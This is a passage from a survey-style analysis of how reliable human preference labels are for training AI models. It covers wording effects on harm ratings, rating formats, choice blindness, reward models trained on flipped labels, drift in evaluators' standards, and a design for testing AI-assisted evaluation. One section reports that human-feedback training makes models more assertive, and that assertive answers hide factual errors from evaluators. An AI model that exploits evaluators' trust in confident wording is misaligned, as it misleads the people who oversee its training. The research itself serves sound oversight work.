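| Tampering with a nuclear reactor's boron controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 58% | 24% |
| All three | | 71% | 16.7% |

The Goldman Sachs pair lowers the total because almost everyone rated both questions near 0, which left little room to differ. In the security pair, the two averages are about 1 point apart, so the wording did not shift ratings in a common direction. Either it raised some people's ratings and lowered others', or people rate imprecisely when a request falls in the middle of the scale. The reactor pair, where one person rated the two versions 100 and 0, is better evidence of a wording effect because its averages differ by 15 points.

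The two reactor requests may not have meant the same thing to the people who rated them, though. One asks how to override the boron controls while ignoring alarms, and the other how to maximize power output by changing boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. An engineer would see the same danger in both, but someone who knows little about reactors could take maximizing output for a normal goal. In that case, a sentence explaining the danger would make the ratings more similar.

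The security pair has a similar problem, because only one version says that the researcher won't exploit the flaws. Ghafouri and colleagues treated a comparable reassurance in a pair about self-injury as a real difference in harm.

The evaluators' ratings did not follow the researcher's classification. They rated the two requests within 15 points of each other 65% of the time in the four pairs the researcher considered different, but only 61% of the time in the reactor and security pairs, which the researcher considered equivalent. In the four different pairs, they rated the supposedly milder request more than 15 points higher 8% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret these reversals as non-attitudes and the large gaps on equivalent pairs as constructed preferences, but noise and different readings of the requests could produce both.

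They also surveyed 15 people, but the results are hard to reconcile. Two people (13%) changed a rating by 15 points or more when the wording changed, yet the average shift across two pairs of requests was 17.7 points. Even if both had moved across the whole scale, the average would have shifted by only 13 points, so the other 13 people would have to account for the rest with changes of less than 15 points in the same direction.

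### Whether inconsistent evaluators judge harm more mildly

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that less consistent evaluators consider requests less harmful. They had three language models sort the PluriHarms requests into 36 themes, such as child harm and privacy. For each person, and each theme with at least five requests, they calculated

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of as many of their ratings drawn at random}}$$

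A ratio near 1 means that a person's ratings of privacy requests, for example, vary as much as their ratings of unrelated requests. A person's ratio had a strong negative correlation (−0.65) with their average harm rating.

But this ratio doesn't show whether people repeat their judgments. Li and colleagues deliberately included requests with different levels of harm, so two requests on the same theme can deserve very different ratings. Someone who rates a mild privacy question 10 and a dangerous one 90 gets a high ratio for telling them apart, while someone who rates every privacy request 80 gets a ratio of 0.

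The limits of a 0–100 scale can also produce a negative correlation. Suppose three evaluators rank ten requests in the same order, and each gives the same ratings every time. The moderate evaluator rates the requests 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90. The strict evaluator would rate each request 30 points higher and the lenient one 30 points lower, but ratings cannot go above 100 or below 0. The five most harmful requests belong to one theme.

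| Evaluator | Average of all ten ratings | Ratings within the theme | Variance within the theme | Expected variance of five random ratings | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 21 | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 250 | 521 | 0.48 |
| Moderate | 45 | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 250 | 917 | 0.27 |
| Strict | 72 | 80, 90, 100, 100, 100 | 80 | 684 | 0.12 |

All three evaluators are perfectly consistent, but the strictest has the lowest ratio. The strict evaluator's ratings of requests within the theme bunch at the top of the scale. The lenient evaluator's ratings of requests outside the theme bunch at the bottom, which lowers the variance of random draws. Dividing by each person's own variance was supposed to make evaluators comparable, but it can't when the scale cuts off ratings of different requests for different people.

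The effect depends on the themed requests being more harmful than the rest, and would reverse if they were milder. They probably are more harmful in PluriHarms, because many of the themes describe harms and the random draws include harmless questions. So part of the −0.65 could come from the scale, but how much is unknown. Simulating perfectly consistent evaluators with the same average ratings as the real ones would give an estimate.

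Ghafouri and colleagues say that removing inconsistent evaluators flips the majority label for 18.6% of requests. They repeatedly drew five evaluators for each of 150 requests and recorded whether most of them rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label on 17 requests, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The reported figure probably combines the two, since 28 of 150 requests is 18.7%. Removing the inconsistent half would then flip only 17 labels, or 11%.

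They also say that this filtering raises average ratings by 13 points, but that is the gap between the two halves. Removing the lower-rated half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

The researchers did not test removing a random half, but doing so would probably have flipped some of the 17 labels too, because majorities of five people are unstable on borderline requests. If the ratio partly measures strictness, a developer who filters by it would also remove lenient people and train a model on a stricter view of harm. Some of that leniency may be a stable opinion. Li and colleagues found that more educated people gave lower harm ratings and people with more experience of online abuse gave higher ones, although the traits they measured explained only about 2% of the variation.

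### Scores, comparisons and screen layout

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether people prefer the same responses when they score them one at a time as when they compare them. Annotators scored single responses from 1 to 7 and separately compared pairs of the same responses, with "equal" as an option. The preferences implied by the scores contradicted the direct comparisons on 58% of 500 pairs.

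This figure overstates how often the format reversed a preference. If the three possible answers were equally common in both formats, random answers would disagree 67% of the time. A tie in one format and a winner in the other also counts as a disagreement, and ties must have been common because about 80% of responses scored 5, 6 or 7. Annotators also disagreed within each format. One annotator's comparisons matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when just one side answered "equal". One annotator's scores differed from the average of three others by about 1 point, which is enough to reverse the order of two responses that both score between 5 and 7.

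Some apparent contradictions also arise because the rating scale is too coarse. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators compared responses that already had helpfulness scores. They consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal scores. Their preference in these pairs was smaller than one step on the scale.

Bansal and colleagues read examples of contradictory judgments and found that annotators gave higher scores to denser responses but favored accuracy when comparing two responses. A coarse scale can't explain this difference, and a vague question is a less likely explanation because the instructions named the same qualities for both tasks. The difference fits Slovic's idea that people give the most important attribute more weight when they choose between options. It is the best evidence of constructed preferences among these format studies, though it depends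 on the researchers' reading of examples.

The format also affected which AI system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its comparisons. Each reward model then picked the best of several responses from the same language model, and human judges evaluated the picks against a reference model's responses. When the judges compared responses, picking with the comparison-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 points, about twice the 5.3-point gain from the score-trained one. When they scored responses instead, the gains were nearly equal, at 4 points for the comparison-trained model and 5 for the score-trained one.

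Agreement between annotators can also be lower with a new annotation interface. *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) studied six trained annotators at Google who had worked on summaries for at least six months. In the existing interface, they picked the best of five summaries. In the new one, they could highlight words and ranked as many of the best summaries as they wanted. Average kappa for the top choice fell from 0.59 to 0.46, or from 67% to 57% agreement if people pick all five summaries equally often.

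The researchers changed the interface and the task at the same time, and the annotators were new to both. Kappa recovered to 0.52 in the last 100 annotations, so unfamiliarity probably explains some of the drop. The study doesn't show whether any annotator would have picked a different summary in the old interface. All six annotators said highlighting was useful, although one never used it.

The order of the responses seems to matter less. Annotators in *HelpSteer2-Preference* preferred the second response 5.1 percentage points more often than the first. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, which could explain some or all of the gap. If instead annotators chose the second response because of its position in about 5% of pairs, reversing the order would flip those choices and add about 5 points to the rate at which people contradict themselves. A slight lean toward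 the second response on every pair would add less.

*PARIKSHA* (2024), a comparison of human and AI evaluators in several languages, repeated 10% of its pairs with the order reversed. Human verdicts stayed the same more than 90% of the time, and people picked the first and second options about equally often. Chatbot users repeated only 68% of their choices after three days, but the *PARIKSHA* evaluators may have remembered the pairs. To avoid this problem, *FiRE* (2026), a project on ranking machine translations, tested position effects only in AI judges.

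### Telling evaluators who is asking

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (*Contextualized Evaluations*, 2024) studied queries that leave out information an evaluator needs. They sampled 3,580 queries from five datasets for testing language models. GPT-4o classified 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as incomplete, with some queries in several categories. Three language models agreed that 1,881 of the queries needed more context. The models then supplied it as follow-up questions with answers, such as whether a person asking about coffee has high blood pressure.

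Human evaluators compared responses to 100 queries from each of three pairs of AI models, under three conditions:

- Neither the models nor the evaluators had the context.
- Only the evaluators had the context.
- Both had the context.

Three people judged each pair of responses in each condition. Each evaluator worked in only one condition, so they could not remember an earlier answer, but the results also can't show whether anyone changed their mind.

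Context raised agreement between human evaluators by about 3 to 5 points, but the increase was statistically significant only in some comparisons. Context also sometimes changed which model won. When the models had the context too, they wrote different responses, so a new winner may have won because it used the context better. The condition in which only evaluators had the context is the fairer test of their judgment.

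Evaluators with context also had to first check whether each response met each of the query's requirements, of which there were about nine on average. Following the same checklist might have raised agreement even if the context contained no useful information.

This experiment is the clearest example of a vague question, but the small gain suggests that vagueness causes only a minority of disagreements. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues examined contested pairs and found that only about a fifth involved requests with several valid interpretations.

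### Style and confident wording

Malaviya and colleagues also asked evaluators to explain their choices. When evaluators had context, the share of explanations based on surface qualities such as style fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. Evaluators seem to rely more on how a response looks when they don't know what the user needs.

Style can also affect how people judge facts. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) had language models write answers with different levels of assertiveness and complexity, and asked people to mark errors. People were less likely to notice factual errors in assertive answers. The researchers also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models disproportionately more assertive.

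The evaluators are making a mistake, because whether an answer contains a false statement does not depend on who is asking or on the evaluator's taste. Neither a vague question nor a constructed preference explains this well. Repeating the question probably wouldn't expose the mistake, because someone who trusts a confident tone today will probably trust it next week.

Preferred and rejected responses had about the same average length in Bansal and colleagues' human comparisons, so length had no clear overall effect. But if some people like long responses and others like short ones, as the disagreements in MultiPref suggest, their preferences would cancel out in the average.

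### Evaluators who don't notice a swapped choice

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether evaluators notice when someone swaps the response they picked for the one they rejected. Psychologists call failing to notice such a swap "choice blindness". In the original choice blindness experiment, people chose between pictures of faces and missed 87% of the swaps.

Wu recruited 50 people to compare pairs of short AI responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences collected by Anthropic. Each participant judged 20 pairs. After 10 of these judgments, a new page showed only the chosen response and asked for a reason. In four of those 10 cases, the page instead showed the rejected response and told participants that they had picked it. Participants did not object to 91% of these 200 swaps.

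Wu's experiment shows that people monitor their own choices poorly. The 91% figure isn't the rate at which evaluators change their preferences, because Wu never asked participants to judge the same pair again. Ordinary annotation pipelines also record the original click, and nobody swaps it afterwards.

Even so, 91% may be too high, because a swap counted as noticed only if the participant wrote that the response was not the one they had picked. Language models sorted the explanations, and Wu checked the results by hand.

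| What participants wrote | Swaps |
|---|---|
| That this was not the response they had picked | 18 (9%) |
| Reasons that matched the response they had picked | 69 (34.5%) |
| Reasons that matched the swapped response | 42 (21%) |
| Reasons too vague to match to either | 71 (35.5%) |

Only 42 explanations show that the participant had taken in the swapped text and defended it. The 69 explanations that matched the original choice may come from participants who wrote from memory without rereading the page, or who noticed the swap and took it for a technical fault. Of the 39 participants who never objected, nine described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. The 11 participants who objected at least once did so for 18 of the 44 swaps they saw (41%).

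The responses were also easy to confuse. All were between 50 and 500 characters long, and Wu excluded only pairs with nearly identical text. Participants agreed with the dataset's labels 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so many probably had no strong preference. People without real preferences would be expected to show choice blindness, but people with firm preferences might also show it if they didn't reread the page.

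The result matters most for developers who ask evaluators to explain their choices. If people can justify a choice they did not make, their explanations are weak evidence of why they chose anything, and this applies to the explanations that Malaviya and colleagues used to measure reliance on style. Wu also cites experiments in which people's later choices and voting intentions moved toward the swapped answer. An annotation tool that displayed someone's earlier choices incorrectly might therefore change their later ones.

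### Why accuracy hides damaged labels

In a separate experiment that did not use the human participants' choices, Wu reversed randomly chosen labels in HH-RLHF and trained reward models on the altered data. The table gives results for the smaller of two models, which has 86 million parameters. Accuracy is the share of 8,552 test pairs with unaltered labels in which a model scores the labeled winner higher.

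| Labels reversed | Loss of accuracy | Pairs on which the preferred response changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

Reversing 30% of the training labels changed which response the model preferred on 20% of the test pairs, but lowered its accuracy by only 4.5 points. About 12% of pairs must have changed from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right, and the drop in accuracy is only the difference between the two. Some of these changes would also appear between two models trained on the same clean labels from different random starting points.

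Randomly reversing labels also shrinks the gap between two rewards before it changes which is higher. In the earlier example, reversing 20% of labels cuts a 90% majority for one response to 74%, so a well-trained model still ranks the two responses correctly. But the reward gap that fits the labels falls from 2.20 to 1.05.

Wu found that reversing about 16% of labels halved the average reward gap for the smaller model, while halving it for a model with 2 billion parameters took 33%. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts halving at 19% for a pair with a 90–10 split and at 25% for a nearly even one. The smaller gaps are therefore roughly what a model should learn from noisier labels, and a developer could correct them by multiplying the rewards, but the changed rankings are a bigger problem. The smaller model also relied more on length as more labels were reversed. The correlation between length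 and reward rose from 0.16 to 0.29 when 30% of labels were reversed.

Wu then had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and used a model trained on clean labels to grade the picks. When half the training labels were reversed, the picks were no better than random, because labels reversed half the time contain no information. But the reward model trained on those labels still gave its picks higher scores when it had more responses to choose from. The highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of two, even if the scores are meaningless, so rising scores aren't reliable evidence that a reward model works.

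Which labels are reversed also matters. Wu again reversed 30% of the labels, this time choosing the pairs with either the largest or the smallest reward gaps. Reversing the large-gap pairs changed 23% of the smaller model's preferences, and reversing the small-gap pairs changed 40%. This is surprising. If evaluators had been nearly indifferent on the small-gap pairs, their labels would have been almost random, and reversing them would have done little harm. Evaluators must have had clearer preferences on many of these pairs than the reward model had learned. A developer who treats a small reward gap as a sign that evaluators had no preference could throw out useful labels.

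Wu found that statistical tests can detect reversed labels even when only 10% are reversed, but the tests require either several trained models or a reference known to be clean, which developers rarely have. Showing evaluators some of the same pairs again requires neither.

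## Whether evaluators' standards drift over time

Evaluators' standards can drift, but much of the measured change between sessions could be ordinary inconsistency. The clearest signs of drift come from chatbot users, who liked a warm, friendly style less over four weeks, and from nine experts who relabeled the same pages after a month, six of whom moved in a consistent direction. Hardly any of the evidence comes from the people who produce RLHF data.

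### Four causes and the traces they leave

An evaluator's answers can change over time because the evaluator gets tired, learns the task, revises their criteria after seeing more outputs, or comes to value something different. Developers need to know which of these happened, because they should discard answers given while the evaluator was tired or still learning the task, but relabel old items if the criteria changed and retrain the model if the evaluator's values changed.

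| Cause | When answers change | What the data look like | What separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Late in a session | Faster answers, long runs of one label, more flips | It goes away after a rest |
| Learning the task | Over the first items | Faster answers, fewer flips | It levels off and survives a break |
| Revised criteria | After outputs of a new kind | Answers change together on all items that share a feature | The evaluator can state the new rule and wants to correct earlier answers |
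| Changed value | Across sessions | Answers change together, in other tasks too | It lasts whatever outputs the evaluator has just seen |

Annotators get faster both as they learn a task and as they tire, so speed alone can't distinguish learning from fatigue. In *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018), annotation times dropped over roughly the first 25 tweets, probably because of learning, since few people tire that soon. The researchers compared those tweets with the next 25 and ignored later ones, partly because the dataset showed possible signs of fatigue.

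A run of identical labels is a more specific sign of fatigue, because it may mean that the annotator has stopped reading. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labeled texts in batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches. Two of the three people produced most of the long runs, and chance-corrected agreement fell most steeply in the same batches.

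Runs of the same label can also lengthen because the texts change. If three labels are equally common and come in random order, the average run is 1.5 labels long. If one label rises to 60% and the others fall to 20% each, the average is about 1.8, even if the annotators are not tired. Such a shift in label frequencies can also lower kappa. Repeating some early texts in the late batches would show whether the annotators or the texts had changed.

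Some studies check for fatigue by timing evaluators. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) logged how long each participant spent on each of 60 pairs of stories. The study kept the answers of one very fast annotator, a professional reader, partly because that person's pace stayed the same throughout. A steady pace rules out rushing at the end, but it doesn't rule out skimming every pair.

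The items an evaluator has just seen can also shift their judgment. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, they gave the next texts lower subjectivity scores than they otherwise might have. Because each annotator saw the texts in a different random order, this effect would look like disagreement between annotators. The effect reverses when the texts change, so it isn't drift.

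Drift is more likely when evaluators don't see replies in random order. If they always reach the longest replies at the end of a shift, a reward model trained on their ratings can't separate a dislike of long replies from a dislike of reading them when tired. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for similar distortions, which come from changes in the rater's state during annotation and may persist through training.

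### Choosing who gets a kidney

The most detailed study of change across sessions used a moral question instead of AI outputs. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) showed people two hypothetical patients and asked which should get the only available kidney. Each patient had eight features, including years on the waiting list, years of life the transplant would add, number of dependents and past violent crimes. Like evaluators choosing between an accurate reply and a thorough one, participants had to compare two options and weigh trade-offs.

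The researchers asked for five sessions of 60 comparisons, and consecutive sessions were about 45 hours apart on average. Six scenarios appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new random order each time so that people would not recognize them. In the two easiest scenarios, seven features favored one patient and one favored the other, while in the two hardest, four features favored each patient.

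Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions, and the results describe only them. People who return for a third session may be more careful than those who drop out.

#### From departures to flips

Keswani and colleagues asked people to choose between two patients in the same scenario repeatedly, and measured how often each person departed from their own most common choice. On average, people did so in 6–20% of answers, depending on the scenario, and more often in scenarios with more trade-offs.

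A departure rate of q gives a flip rate of 2q(1−q), by the formula for self-disagreement, so 6% becomes 11% and 20% becomes 32%. These flip rates are rough upper limits, because people differ in how often they depart. If half of them depart 40% of the time and the other half never do, the average departure rate is 20%, but the average flip rate is only 24%. Having few repeats per person can push the calculated flip rate above the formula's value. Someone who departs twice in ten answers has 16 differing pairs of answers out of 45, or 36% instead of 32%.

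Evaluators saw each scenario repeatedly, both within a session and across sessions, so the design could have separated noise from change in their standards. But the stability score pools both kinds of repeat.

Keswani and colleagues argue that the departures aren't just random noise, because people were less stable on scenarios that were difficult for them, when they weighed more features, and when they took longer. The link with difficulty doesn't support this, because the study defined a scenario as difficult when a person's estimated priorities for the two patients were close, and under the Bradley-Terry formula, random variation flips the most answers on close pairs.

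#### The earlier study

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (*On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, 2024) ran an earlier, smaller version with ten sessions over two weeks. They analyzed 19 people in one study and 52 in another, excluding those who gave fewer than half of the answers. In the larger study, people departed from their usual choice in 1% or less of answers to each of the three uncontroversial scenarios, but in 12–14% of answers to each of the three controversial ones.

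Carelessness is an unlikely explanation. After each choice, participants saw a confirmation window, and they went back to change their answer less than 2% of the time. On the controversial scenarios, they also took longer to give unusual answers than their usual ones, for example 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1.

Unlike the preference datasets in earlier sections, this study had the same people judge the same pairs many times, so disagreement between people can be compared with inconsistency within one person. On the most evenly split scenario, 52.9% of all answers favored the first patient, so two different people disagreed about 50% of the time. One person's answers departed from their usual choice 13.6% of the time, so two answers from the same person differed at most about 24% of the time. By Saravanan and colleagues' result, the remaining 26 percentage points are twice the variance, across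 people, of the probability of choosing the first patient. The standard deviation of that probability is therefore about 0.36 (the maximum possible is 0.5). Most of the even split came from people with different and fairly steady preferences.

#### Changes in the fitted model

Repeated scenarios cover only a few pairs, so both teams also looked for changes in how people decide. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's 60 answers in each session to predict their choices from the patients' features. They then applied each person's models from two sessions to 10,000 random pairs of patients and measured how often the predictions matched, corrected for chance. They call this measure model stability.

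If evaluators' standards drift, models from distant sessions should agree less than models from neighboring ones. They did, but the correlation between agreement and elapsed time was only −0.12, so time accounts for 1% to 2% of the variation in rank. Even this weak correlation may partly reflect which people stayed, because the longest gaps come from those who did all five sessions. The sessions also covered only about eight days, which leaves little time for standards to change.

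Models fitted to one person's answers from different sessions would disagree even if the person had not changed, since 60 answers aren't enough to determine how someone weighs the features. Boerstler and colleagues measured this effect by simulating a chooser who applied one fixed rule to every pair of patients, giving the kidney to whoever had waited longer and using other features only to break ties. Models fitted to this chooser's separate sessions agreed 88.6% of the time, compared with 79.6% for the 52 real people. The researchers took the 9-point gap as evidence that people change how they decide.

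However, the simulated chooser is perfectly consistent. Someone with fixed priorities who chooses inconsistently on close calls would also produce models that agree less than 88.6% of the time. The 9-point gap therefore combines changing priorities with noise, and simulating such a person would show how much of the gap remains to be explained by changing priorities.

Boerstler and colleagues were also surprised that models of different people agreed 73.4% of the time, almost as often as models of the same person from different sessions. But they fitted each model in the first comparison to all of a person's sessions, and each model in the second to only one session. A model fitted to less data is less precise, so the comparison understates how consistent each person is across sessions.

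#### Four groups of participants

Keswani and colleagues divided their 404 participants at the median of each measure, which gives four groups.

| Answers to repeated scenarios | Fitted model | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 147 | Relied more and more on their most important feature |
| Steady | Changing | 49 | The same, but started with a more complex way of deciding |
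| Unsteady | Steady | 55 | Kept weighing many features, with little change |
| Unsteady | Changing | 153 | Weighed the most features and kept changing their weights |

A median split would put about half of the people in the unsteady groups even if everyone were very consistent, so the group sizes don't show how common drift is. The researchers also report that the last group's feature weights shifted strongly as the sessions went on (a correlation of 0.74), but their measure adds up the changes from each session to the next, so it can never go down. The useful finding is that this group's total was higher than the others'.

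They then trained AI models to predict each person's choices. A neural network trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the group that was unsteady on both measures than for the group that was steady on both. For a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's pooled answers, the difference was 5 points, but it predicted every group less accurately. Noise alone would produce the higher error rate, because no model can reliably predict a choice that a person makes almost at random.

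An error rate that rises as the training data get older would be evidence of drift. For the group that was unsteady on both measures, the error rate rose in three of four tests, but the rise was small. For a network trained on the first session, a tenfold increase in the number of choices since training added about 3 percentage points to an error rate that began near 24%.

### Why choices alone can't separate moral change from noise

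The first two groups in the table came to rely on fewer features. They may have got tired and looked only at the feature that mattered most to them, or they may have worked out what they cared about, as Hoeffler and Ariely's theory of settling preferences predicts. Both would make their choices simpler and more consistent, so they would look the same under either explanation.

A developer who thinks the evaluators grew tired should trust their early answers, when they were still considering everything, while one who thinks they had made up their minds should trust the late ones. The unsteady groups are also hard to interpret. They may not have formed a view yet, or they may consider each case afresh because a life is at stake. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices are not enough, even over many sessions, because they don't include the reasons someone changed.

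Asking evaluators for their reasons helps only if they know them. The researchers asked those who finished all five sessions how much each feature had influenced them, and compared what they said with the fitted models. The two tended to differ more for people with steady answers, who used few features but said that more had influenced them.

Researchers might do better to show people two of their own conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by. Someone who picks the later answer across many scenarios and can say what changed their mind has probably changed their view, while someone who calls the later answers mistakes has not. But people may defend whichever answer the researcher presents as their latest, as Wu's experiment with swapped choices suggests.

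### Criteria that change while people grade

People who judge AI outputs often don't know what they want until they have seen some. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine professionals use a tool for building automatic checks on a language model's output. The model had to extract up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets, and the professionals marked its answers good or bad.

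Shankar and colleagues observed what they call criteria drift. Five people wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first rejected any answer with an entity that was not a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, they wanted to accept those in which most of the entities were proper nouns. Another participant had to rethink a rule about hashtags after noticing that the model sometimes copied "#Nike" and sometimes wrote "Nike".

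These changes are reasonable, because the professionals had written their rules before they knew which mistakes the model made, and the rules turned out to be too strict or too vague. But each change leaves two standards in one dataset, so an answer that failed early on would have passed later. Several participants went back to correct their earlier grades, but evaluators in ordinary annotation projects see each pair once and may not be able to do this.

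One participant twice marked an answer bad to stay consistent with earlier grades, though they did not think it was bad. Repeating questions would not reveal this kind of drift, because the evaluator would give the same answer both times even though their standard had changed.

The study lasted about an hour per person and did not measure how many grades would have changed, so it shows that criteria drift happens but not how much it matters. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues studied the same problem a decade earlier in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (2014) and called it concept evolution. Their example is someone whose idea of spam changes while they are labeling it.

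In Amershi (2016), nine machine learning experts labeled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times. The labels of six of the nine changed significantly on a test of symmetry.

The test of symmetry gives better evidence of a shift than the 81.7% does, because it checks whether labels changed more in one direction than the other. Noise produces about equal numbers of changes in each direction. With two labels, someone who changed their labels on 37 of 200 pages would need about 25 changes one way and 12 the other for the test to detect a shift. At the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce fewer than one such person in a group of nine.

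The test can't show why the six experts shifted. They may have refined their idea of the category while labeling, or forgotten after four weeks where they had drawn the line. As a remedy, Kulesza and colleagues propose structured labeling, which lets people group and tag items while they are still deciding. Someone who changes their mind about a kind of page can then relabel the whole group at once instead of leaving some pages under the old rule.

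### Chatbot users over several weeks

How much people like a chatbot could drift as they use it every day. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 2,028 UK adults agreed to talk to an AI model every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal activations to make it warmer or colder, and randomly assigned each person to one version. Participants rated every conversation from 0 to 100.

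In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. Noise would not move the averages of two large, randomly assigned groups steadily toward each other.

Warm and cold versions received about equal helpfulness ratings throughout the month, even though people's enjoyment of each style changed. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, which developers typically use for training, overestimate how much people will like a relationship-seeking model in the long run. An evaluator who compares two short replies is in roughly the position of a participant in the first session. But each participant rated only one version, so the study doesn't show how often someone choosing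 between a warm and a cold reply would have changed their choice over the month.

In a second month-long trial, the average hid a lot of individual change. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The share who said they would choose an AI to talk to about personal issues rose from 25.4% before the trial to 31.9% after it.

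The reported mean change of 6.5 points and t-value of 3.88 imply that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 0.52. Each person's change can only be −1, 0 or 1, so about 28% of people must have changed their answer, roughly 17% toward AI and 11% away from it. Most of these changes canceled out, so the 28% figure alone would greatly overstate the net drift.

The researchers assigned topics at random, which helps to show what caused the net change. The share rose by 11.6 points among people told to discuss personal topics and by 9.5 among those who could talk about anything, but fell by 1.2 among those who discussed non-personal topics. Answering the question twice can't explain the rise, because all three groups did that. The groups started from different levels (31.6% for personal topics and 20.2% for non-personal ones), though the researchers controlled for this. The question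 was also about whom to talk to, so people could change their answer without changing their view of what makes a good reply.

Other studies found changes in opposite directions. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people in every condition found the chatbot more competent and useful over successive sessions. An earlier three-week study, described in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), found that people felt less drawn to a chatbot over time. The chatbots and the questions differed, so a developer can't assume that evaluators will become either more lenient or stricter with experience.

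### Changes that only look like drift

A dataset's average preferences can change even if no individual evaluator's preferences do. According to the survey *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), Karpinska and colleagues found in 2021 that the same evaluation on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk could give different results on different days of the week. This doesn't show that anyone's standards changed, because crowdworkers choose when to work and different people may have answered on each day.

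Turnover has the same effect over longer periods. Suppose one group of evaluators picks the longer reply 80% of the time and another picks it 30% of the time, and neither rate changes. If the first group provides 60% of the labels in January and 40% in June, the overall preference for longer replies falls from 60% to 50%. A developer who trusted the June average might shorten the model's replies when only the mix of evaluators had changed.

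The outputs can change too. As a model's replies become more alike during training, evaluators will agree less often even if their standards stay the same. In *Tailored to you*, people disclosed more about themselves as the sessions went on, which may have given the chatbot more information to use. So part of the rise in perceived usefulness could reflect better replies rather than a change in the raters.

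None of these studies followed evaluators through an RLHF project. The kidney studies used hypothetical patients, Amershi's experts labeled pages, and the chatbot users rated their own conversations. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* raises the possibility of changes during annotation, and Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency across similar prompts rather than over time. Most pairs in the usual datasets have only one label, so those datasets would not reveal drift.

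A developer could measure drift by showing the same evaluators a fixed set of pairs every few weeks, mixed in with new ones. If their answers to the old pairs changed mostly in one direction, their standards would have drifted. The set would have to be large enough that evaluators don't remember the pairs, and it should include difficult ones, because in the kidney studies judgments of the easy cases hardly changed.

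## Separating the effect of AI help from ordinary inconsistency

Evaluators miss errors in long or technical outputs, so some developers give them help from another AI system, such as a written critique of the output. Researchers call this assisted evaluation. To test whether the help changes evaluators' preferences, a developer could show them a pair of outputs, record their choice, then add the critique and count how many switch.

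The number of choices that change after evaluators read an AI critique is weak evidence that the critique had an effect. Even without help, an evaluator with a choice probability of 0.8 changes 32% of their answers on a second look. If 30% of choices change after evaluators read a critique, the critique may have had no effect, or may even have made evaluators more consistent.

The count of changed answers can also understate the effect. If the first answer is still on the screen when the critique appears, most people will keep it unless they have a reason to change. Without the critique, they might change only 3% of their answers, so a rate of 10% with it would be a large effect. Researchers therefore can't borrow a baseline from another project. Chatbot users changed 32% of their judgments after three days, but that rate is a poor guide to how often evaluators change their answers after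 a minute.

### A design with repeats in both conditions

A study can separate the effect of AI help from ordinary inconsistency if evaluators repeat some judgments without help both times, some with help both times, and some with help only one of the two times.

1. Choose the pairs before anyone judges them. For each evaluator and pair, pick one of three sequences at random: unaided twice, unaided then aided, or aided twice.
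2. Put a delay and many other pairs between the two looks.
3. Keep everything else the same. A critique gives people a reason to reread the outputs, so ask evaluators without one to reread them too.
4. Save the critique that each evaluator saw, and note which output it favored.
5. Compare how often the two answers differ in each sequence.

Let p be the choice probability without help and q the probability with it. By the disagreement identity, the excess is

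$$D_{\text{unaided, aided}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(D_{\text{unaided twice}} + D_{\text{aided twice}}\big) = \text{average of } (p-q)^2$$

where each D is the share of repeats in which the answer changed.

| Without help (p) | With help (q) | Two unaided answers differ | Unaided and aided answers differ | Two aided answers differ | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 32% | 32% | 32% | 0 points |
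| 0.8 | 0.9 | 32% | 26% | 18% | 1 point |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 32% | 68% | 32% | 36 points |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 25 points |

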